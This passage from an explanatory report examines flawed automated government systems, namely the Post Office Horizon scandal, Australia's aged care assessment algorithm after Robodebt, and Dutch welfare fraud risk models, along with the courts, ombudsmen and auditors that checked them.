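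It is unclear how much of this the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, admitted false accounting over about £36,000 after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge if she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon.

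In 2021, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. It had treated shortfalls recorded by the unreliable Horizon system as definite losses and left the accused to prove otherwise. The legal presumption that computers work correctly made this easier, but the Post Office also withheld evidence that might have rebutted that presumption.

### Fujitsu's engineers as witnesses

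Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution at Misra's trial and supplied statements for other cases. In English law, an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays, and it includes disclosing facts that might weaken the expert's own opinion. Jenkins understood Horizon better than almost anyone, but he worked for the company whose product was in question.

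Weeks before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had caused mismatched accounts in about 60 branches. According to the notes of their meeting, news of the bug might damage confidence in Horizon and affect ongoing legal cases. Jenkins had written a paper about the bug. It reached the Post Office's lawyers days before the trial, but the defence did not receive it.

The Post Office had also considered an independent review of Horizon that summer. Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, wrote an internal report in August 2010 that defended the system and advised against a review. He warned that the company would have to disclose any review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. This risk was the company's main incentive not to look for faults. Ismay later told the public inquiry that managers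 had asked him only for reasons to be confident in Horizon. His report was therefore a poor basis for assurance that the system was reliable.

### Second Sight and the Clarke advice

Members of parliament, led by James Arbuthnot, pressed for an outside investigation. In 2012 the Post Office appointed Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to establish whether Horizon, including its training and support, had systemic problems. The MPs and the subpostmasters' campaign accepted the choice of firm, but the Post Office paid the firm, controlled its access to documents and could end its contract.

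Second Sight published an interim report in July 2013 describing two bugs that had affected 76 branches. One bug had created a temporary shortfall of £9,800 at a single branch. Second Sight also wrote that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems in the software. The Post Office publicised that statement, and the responsible minister repeated it in parliament, although the investigation was unfinished and had already confirmed the two bugs.

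The report did prompt important legal advice to the Post Office. Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted cases for the company, learned that Jenkins had told Second Sight about the bugs, which Jenkins had not mentioned in his statements to courts. In written advice dated 15 July 2013, Clarke concluded that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness and that the Post Office should never use him as an expert again. Clarke added that the company had failed in its own duties as a prosecutor. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.

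In a second piece of advice that August, Clarke warned the Post Office about reports that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes from calls about Horizon's problems. His firm then reviewed past prosecutions, but only as far back as 2010. The Post Office did not give the July advice to the people it had convicted. Like Palmen's memo in the Netherlands, the advice stayed secret for years, and the subpostmasters' lawyers learned of it only in November 2020.

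Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme, to which 150 people applied. In February 2015 one of its directors, Ian Henderson, told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office had refused the firm full access to its prosecution files. The Post Office argued that prosecutions were outside the firm's remit and expertise. It ended the engagement the following month, as Second Sight was finishing a second general report. In that report, Second Sight concluded that Horizon could, in some circumstances, be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. The Post Office published a rebuttal.

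The company's chairman then commissioned a review from the barrister Jonathan Swift, who in early 2016 recommended further work on remote access and past prosecutions. The chairman did not share the review with the full board. When the subpostmasters sued, the Post Office followed legal advice and stopped the further work. As with PwC in Australia, the client decided how far a hired reviewer's work went and who saw it.

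### The Bates judgments

The lawsuit, Bates v Post Office, took its name from Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who led the campaign. In the first main judgment, in March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser held that the contract required the Post Office to record transactions accurately, investigate shortfalls and establish that a shortfall was a genuine loss before recovering it from a subpostmaster. The Post Office responded by asking him to step aside for apparent bias while the trial about Horizon itself was under way. He refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

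In the second main judgment, in December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. Its replacement was better but still had many bugs, and only the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust. Bugs in the first two versions could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

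The Post Office's expert had calculated that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' shortfalls. Fraser gave the calculation no weight because it rested on unsupportable assumptions. The claimants had their own expert, and the court could order the Post Office to hand over Fujitsu's error records and make its witnesses available for cross-examination. Subpostmasters who had been prosecuted individually had none of these advantages.

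The case settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of that, leaving the claimants about £20,000 each on average. Lord Beamish, a former MP who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

### The convictions and the 2024 act

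The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of the 900 or more cases that ended in conviction. Any person or company in England and Wales may bring a private prosecution, so no outside prosecutor had to approve its cases. Public prosecutors brought most of the other cases, including those in Scotland, and these also led to wrongful convictions based on Horizon data.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible and that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. But each person had to appeal separately, and many did not want to return to court. By the start of 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. That January, a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national political issue.

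Parliament then quashed the rest in one step. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, in force from 24 May 2024, cleared people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland whose cases met conditions on their job, the offence and the date. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar law. Neither law required anyone to prove their innocence, so they probably cleared some people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted this because case-by-case appeals would have taken years, and the flawed evidence often made it impossible to tell who was guilty.

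The Westminster act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected and people whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted. It also excluded convictions based on Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s. The Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal in March 2026, according to Beamish. A third Capture conviction had reached the appeal court by November, according to a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

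### The public inquiry

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has examined the scandal since 2020. It held 226 days of hearings and took evidence in person from 298 witnesses (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

The first volume of Williams's final report, published on 8 July 2025, covers human impact and redress. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the company maintained that its data was always accurate. Most of his recommendations concern compensation. One asked the government to explain what it means by "full and fair" redress (Department for Business and Trade, *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)*, 2025).

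The remaining part of the report will cover "who knew what and when", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as unlikely. The report had still not appeared at the start of December. The delay also affects the criminal investigation, because the police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges. On 30 November 2026 they said they were focusing on 15 suspects.

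### Reform of the presumption in 2026

The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice sought views on it until April 2025. It suggested that any change should apply only to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not to material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In its response, the professional body BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, called the presumption increasingly unfit, according to Computer Weekly.

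In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. They could have admitted other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, objected that about 90 per cent of criminal cases involve some computer evidence. She argued that without the presumption, defence lawyers could make prosecutors prove that every device was reliable. In rape cases that rely on social media messages, prosecutors might need statements from foreign companies that British police cannot compel. The objection is serious against bringing back section 69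 but weaker against Chakrabarti's amendment, which let courts accept evidence that nobody could reasonably dispute. Levitt replied that even the narrower version would cover routine material such as police camera footage. Arbuthnot, now a member of the Lords, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function.

Levitt promised new court rules instead, with extra safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law without it on 29 April.

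Whether the rules will help depends mainly on disclosure. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Levitt answered that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove that the computer was accurate. But Misra had raised the issue in 2010, and she lacked the records to support it.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, is independent of the government and has so far moved cautiously. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, but the stated aim was to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting it. In June the committee signed a set of rule changes at a meeting with no separate item on computer evidence. Its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) also record its view that procedural rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible,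 because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common law rule, so new procedural rules could probably make it easier to rebut but not abolish it.

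## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm after Robodebt

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded care older Australians can receive at home. The staff who interview them cannot change the result, even when they think it is wrong. Two years earlier, the government accepted the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on automated decisions, so this system is an early test of whether the inquiry changed how departments work.

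The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing developed for Support at Home. This programme pays for help such as nursing, personal care and cleaning. The tool's results became binding when a new Aged Care Act took effect.

### How an interview becomes a level of care

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, which includes up to 11 established clinical tests. For someone with complex needs, this can take three hours. The algorithm then applies rules to the answers to place the person in one of eight levels of ongoing home support, according to Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for receiving help.

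The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the first algorithm. The first layer covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make one case more complex than others like it. The Aged Care Rules, which supplement the act, set out the first two layers but omit the third layer's regression equations, the statistical formulas that give each factor a weight.

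The department says the tool is rules-based and does not use machine learning. But a regression equation normally takes its weights from data, so the third layer probably depends on statistics as well as on rules officials wrote.

Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm does not use them when it sets the level of funding. According to Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that assessors use the notes later, when they write a support plan.

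David Pocock, an independent senator, described a man with very poor eyesight who could find his way to the toilet because he knew his house well, but could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and put him on level two, although Pocock said any experienced clinician could see he needed level four. This is one senator's account of one case, but it shows how a questionnaire can contain accurate answers and still miss a serious need.

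### Why assessors lost the override

In the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the human override, but assessors received detailed instructions much later. The department scheduled a new edition of its assessment manual for 31 October 2025, the day before the new act took effect, and its emails show that officials were still discussing example scenarios less than two weeks earlier.

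Under the new manual, assessors could still depart from the algorithm to recommend a place in a care home or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. The software still had an override function, but the law and the department's instructions stopped assessors from using it. Staff prepared an answer saying there would be no exception for First Nations people, in case anyone asked.

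An "assessment delegate", who works with the assessor, makes the formal decision. When Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by confirming that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that the answers describe the person accurately. The human check therefore covers the algorithm's inputs but not its output.

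The department had a serious reason for wanting less discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, roughly 20 to 25 per cent of approved home care packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. Differences in need probably don't explain a gap that large. Pugh also pointed to the A$4 billion in unspent funds accumulated in the old programme as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

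A uniform rule does reduce this kind of inequality, but any mistake in it affects everyone the rule covers. The Dutch Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach for eight years partly because it wanted to treat parents equally.

Removing the override also deprived the department of useful evidence. For example, if assessors had raised the level in 300 of 10,000 cases, mostly for people with poor eyesight, the department would have learned that its questionnaire handled eyesight badly. Instead it planned to monitor overrides as possible breaches of its guidance and to raise them with the organisations that employ the assessors. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

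### What a review can change

An older person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a classification, and a delegate can request the correction of an error within 42 days of the decision. A review can correct the record if the assessor wrongly noted that someone can shower alone.

It can probably do much less when the answers are accurate but the level is still too low. According to the department's own talking points, the rules allow only the level of ongoing support that the algorithm assigns. A tribunal hearing an appeal would probably face the same limit, because it also has to apply the rules.

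The figures on reviews are hard to interpret. At the Senate hearing, Pugh said the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025. It had finished 181 of these and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent. Aged Care Guide, a website for families, later reported that reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, which means they changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

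The figures suggest that many of the decisions people challenged were wrong in some way that a reviewer had the power to fix. Neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and some of the changes may have corrected an assessor's mistake.

### What the department tested

Before the launch, department staff drafted an answer to the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. They wrote that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments", that assessors would still use their judgement when they filled in the questionnaire, and that the department would monitor and update the algorithm.

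Those assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released documents. Taylor Fry gave an opinion on whether the data were suitable for building a classification system, but did not review the modelling. It mainly had in mind a system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them, and advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. Its remit did not include whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on its opinion.

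Fewer than 3 per cent of trial participants (fewer than about 660 people) completed each of the incontinence scales and the depression scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because assessors only used these scales with people who met certain criteria, so the low numbers do not mean that the trial was run badly. But they left relatively few cases to show how those conditions affect a person's need for care. Very few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were.

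The department's other main assurance is that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. But designers cannot independently test an algorithm on the same cases they used to adjust it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later pointed out that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide's statement that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout is therefore too strong if it means any version, though it may well be right about the final one.

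Senators asked in mid-2026 whether clinicians had checked the final results. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that an outside organisation had examined the data used to train the algorithm, but that no provider, advocacy group or other expert had audited its results. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, could not confirm that clinicians had independently validated the final algorithm. He said the department had its own clinicians and that there was a clear line from the earlier tests to the finished product. He found it difficult to say whether the final version was, for example, "97 per cent the same" as the one tested. He also defended checking each step of the design instead of evaluating the end product.

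Checking each step is good practice, but the combined result can be wrong for some people even when every step looks sound. A small change late in the design can matter a great deal if it moves the boundary between two levels.

Pocock had suggested having clinicians independently assess a sample of people and comparing their judgements with the algorithm's. Because clinicians also disagree with each other, two would need to assess each person. In a hypothetical sample of 200 people, two clinicians might choose the same level for 140. If the algorithm also agreed with each clinician about 140 times, it would be roughly as reliable as they were. If it agreed with each only 90 times, and usually chose the lower level when they disagreed, the department would have strong evidence that the algorithm was missing something.

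Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises two further objections. The first is that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines the results. This is only partly right, because errors in different tests can also cancel out, but a single small error could still place someone near the boundary between two levels in the wrong one. The second, more serious objection is that no studies have examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Experts had used the assessment answers to score how much support people would need, so they could not take into account anything important that the answers omitted.

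### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

The tool attracted hundreds of complaints in its first months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, and HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office would examine the complaints but not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care, a government watchdog for the sector, listed flaws in the tool among the factors that were too often speeding up older people's decline (*Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry*, 2026).

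The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the office found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change results they judged clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced a result. The report was much blunter than the office's 2017 report on Robodebt.

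The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because an expert who had the equations could probably follow them, but the public did not have them. The official was discussing recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt inquiry, so the department knew before the launch that it could follow the recommendation's provision on independent experts.

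It published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce assessment results. Reproducing the results would not show that the formulas give people the care they need.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with recommendation 17.1 or with 17.2, which concerns a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The first finding seems fair, but it is harder to blame a single department for the second, because only the government as a whole could create such a body.

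The investigation is good evidence that the department had given staff and the public too few ways to discover and correct mistakes, but it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received the wrong result. The Australian National Audit Office has not done this either, as its *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes only a potential audit.

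### The government's reply and the Senate inquiry

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

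How much this will help depends on what counts as exceptional. The man with poor eyesight might not qualify, because many older people see badly. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, his assessor could have raised his level immediately, without showing that his case was rare. Escalating a case also adds another wait for someone who may already be at risk at home.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priority. It is due to be published and presented to parliament in the first half of 2027, so the department should not be able to leave it in draft, as happened to several critical documents during Robodebt. The review would have been more useful before the algorithms began affecting people's care in November 2025.

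The Senate had started its own inquiry into Support at Home three days after the new act took effect, according to the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care. The committee's interim report blamed flawed scoring for severe delays that pushed people into hospitals and care homes too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

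The algorithm cannot have caused all of the delays. The audit office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, when assessors could still override the algorithm, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. A person assigned the wrong level can still wait longer for adequate help, because they have to seek a review or a new assessment.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, has introduced a bill to restore the override. The bill would help people whose assessor notices that the result is wrong, though, as Yesil Science points out, it would not fix the scoring itself. It would also bring back some of the inconsistency that the department wanted to remove. Requiring written reasons for each override, and publishing how often each assessment organisation uses them, would make that inconsistency visible while still letting assessors correct mistakes.

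### What became of the Robodebt recommendations

In its 2023 response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government said it had accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted. In recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, the Commission had asked the government only to consider a legal framework and an audit body, so the government could accept both recommendations without promising to create the framework or the body.

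The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework until January 2025, but the government did not commit to one until July 2026 and has still not put it into law. By July 2026, the algorithm had been setting people's level of care for eight months, and assessors could no longer override it.

Another department used the unfinished reform as a reason for delay. Parliament had legally required the employment department to establish a set of digital protections for people on benefits. The department said it had paused this work in 2023 to avoid conflicting with the government-wide reforms, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The Ombudsman rejected this excuse, calling a delay of over three years followed by "an indefinite commitment to future action" unreasonable.

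In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed a bill on automated decisions. Wright reports in *No more Robodebt* (2026) that it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review for such decisions across aged care, disability support and other federal services. The bill would impose duties on agencies, whereas recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider them. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass without government support.

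### How far the comparison with Robodebt holds

Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. He objects that assessors with clinical training cannot override a result they think is wrong. Robodebt's staff also had to follow the software's rule.

The health department's assurances also resemble those given for Robodebt. Human Services had answered doubts about Robodebt's legality by citing an Ombudsman's report that did not address whether it was legal. The health department answers doubts about the aged care algorithm's clinical accuracy by citing trials of earlier versions. The outside reviewer of those trials had declined to say whether the algorithm could replace a human decision.

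Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the comparison with Robodebt is imperfect, because an assessor still meets the older person at home, while Robodebt sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. This difference is real, although Pugh told the Senate that assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. Also unlike Robodebt, the aged care process does not require the older person to disprove an accusation.

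The two systems differ even more in their legal position. Robodebt had no basis in the Social Security Act, and officials concealed advice that it had none. The new Aged Care Act expressly permits automation, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) publicly lists home support classifications among the decisions it automates. There is no evidence that anyone hid advice that the aged care system was unlawful, although the department blacked out legally privileged passages in the emails it released.

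The algorithm is harder to challenge than Robodebt was because it has lawful authority. Deanna Amato could defeat Robodebt's averaging in court because it contradicted the statute, but an older person who proves that their level is clinically wrong has not proved that it is unlawful. One ground for a challenge may be that the rules leave out the equations for the third layer. According to the department's own notes, delegates must classify people by methods that the rules prescribe. It is doubtful that rules without those equations fully prescribe the method, but only a court could settle that.

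The harm is also harder to count than Robodebt's. Each Robodebt victim had a bill, so the government could eventually calculate and refund what it had taken. Someone who receives too little care has only a letter stating their care level, and may not know that a clinician would have chosen a higher one. If they fall at home in the meantime, a later increase in funding cannot undo the injury. No public figures show how many people are in this position, so it is too early to say whether the tool has done harm on Robodebt's scale.

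## Systems that an outside body stopped or changed

Robodebt, the Dutch benefits system, MiDAS and Horizon all faced some outside check, and each still harmed people for years. These failures alone can't show which checks work, because a list of disasters leaves out any systems that checks stopped in time. Even if ombudsmen had examined eight out of ten harmful systems, they could still be effective, because they might have stopped many others before those did any harm.

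Three Dutch systems and one South African system help fill this gap. The Dutch systems ended after courts, auditors or advisers challenged them, and a court has ruled against the South African system. Four cases are too few to measure how well any safeguard works, but they show what the reviewers could get access to and how much it helped them.

### SyRI and the model the state kept secret

The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, linked the records of different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A statute authorised it from January 2014. Two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to run it, and in practice it was used on poor neighbourhoods. The bodies could supply 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education.

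A processing agency replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Each risk indicator that applied to a person added points, and the agency decoded the records of anyone who scored above a cut-off. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then decided whom to report as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

The government went ahead with SyRI despite objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020). The Council of State, as the government's legal adviser and not as a court, said in 2014 that the system could process almost any personal data.

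In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups sued the state over SyRI, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in their favour 22 months later. The state had told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and that the inspectorate had validated the risk model. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, even to the judges, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court said it therefore could not tell whether the state's description was correct.

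The inspectorate's validation was a clear case of self-certification. It also helped advise the minister on projects as a member of the steering group, could take part in those projects, and chose the final suspects.

The court based its decision on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the law allows it, the purpose is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court accepted that fraud was a pressing problem, and it did not require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. But it held that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

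One main reason was that nobody outside could verify how the model selected people, or rule out that it selected them for their low income or migration background. Analysts checked the results for false positives, but the court gave this little weight because their method was also secret. The other main reason was that no independent body reviewed a project before it started. Each participant judged whether its own data was necessary, and the steering group's members came from bodies with an interest in finding fraud.

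The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI's model was faulty, because the court was reviewing the legislation and its safeguards. Secrecy therefore weakened the state's case, whereas the Post Office had won cases partly because defendants could not see Horizon's error records. The court did not decide how accurate SyRI was, and it refused to order disclosure of the model, noting that the claimants could seek it through a separate administrative procedure.

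The government did not appeal. In a letter to parliament that April, the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment (2020) said no SyRI projects were running and the tool had not proved its worth. AlgorithmWatch reports that agencies had carried out only two of the five projects municipalities requested, and that the newspaper de Volkskrant found no new fraud cases from any of them. Rotterdam's mayor had already halted a project in 2019 because he doubted its legal basis, according to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*.

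The court therefore ended a system that was barely in use, but other public bodies responded to the ruling. The Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems, and many municipal councils questioned the legality of local ones, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. The ruling did not ban risk models in general, and the ministry said it wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

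### Rotterdam's welfare risk model

Rotterdam used its own risk model from 2017 to help choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance, to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators visit their homes and reportedly count toothbrushes.

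The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's audit office, examined the model's variables in 2021. It warned that using fluency in Dutch as a variable could "result in unwanted discrimination", according to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that later investigated the model. The auditors could see this risk from the list of variables, without running the model.

Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, but it is unclear how much the audit contributed. The city told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. It also said that criticism had persuaded it that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Yet the model's code included a script to check whether the model selected some groups too often, and the city confirmed that nobody had used the script.

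Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material for its own test. It had asked dozens of cities for similar systems, and only Rotterdam handed over a working model as well as the code. The city refused on privacy grounds to release the training data, the past cases from which the model had learned. But it sent charts of the data in a web file whose source code contained the records themselves, without names. The city said this should not have happened.

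The journalists tested each variable in two ways. First they compared groups as they appeared in the data, for example the share of women who scored in the top 10 per cent with the share of men who did. A gap between them might come from other differences, such as age. So the journalists then made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a woman and everyone in the other to a man, and scored both. Because the copies differed only in gender, any gap had to come from that variable. They repeated the tests on artificial data to make sure the results did not depend on the people the model had learned from.

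The two methods could give quite different results. Parents' share of the high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but when the journalists set everyone's number of children to one, the proportion with high scores was only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents shared. The table shows results from the second method, including some in which the journalists changed several characteristics at once.

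| Everyone changed to | Compared with | Likelihood of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty | Men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Age affected the risk score more than any other variable, and young people received the highest scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

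The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 per cent better than random selection. In a random sample, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If the city was comparing the share of investigations that found a broken rule, the model's share would have been about 32 per cent, and roughly two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

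The journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke them more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. They also had only the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021. Their reconstruction is strong evidence of what raised a person's score, but much weaker evidence of whether the score was wrong. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, which came out about two years after it suspended the model.

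### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to select new welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then, and tested it for bias before it affected anyone. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find a real problem in a larger share of those it investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers did. The model used 15 variables, none of which was gender or nationality, and staff could see how each one affected the score.

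In late 2021 the developers presented the model, including its variables and bias analysis, to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. According to a project history on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It considered the use of variables such as year of birth discriminatory, and objected that the city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, without enough transparency or democratic control. The developers removed some variables and continued.

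The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western nationality.

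Whether a model looks biased can depend on how one counts its mistakes. The table gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

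Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But if it had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.7 per cent while still catching the same number of faulty applications, only 28 per cent of the flags against them would have been wrong, and the gap on the fourth measure would have grown from 6 percentage points to almost 12. When one group really has more faulty applications than another, a model generally cannot be equal on every measure at once.

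To correct the bias, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases where a non-Western applicant's application had been fine or a Western applicant's had needed investigation, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

The city then published its plan for a live pilot on the Dutch government's algorithm register. It cited its bias analysis to list equal treatment among the new approach's advantages, and said it would decide after the pilot whether the model was better for residents. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website.

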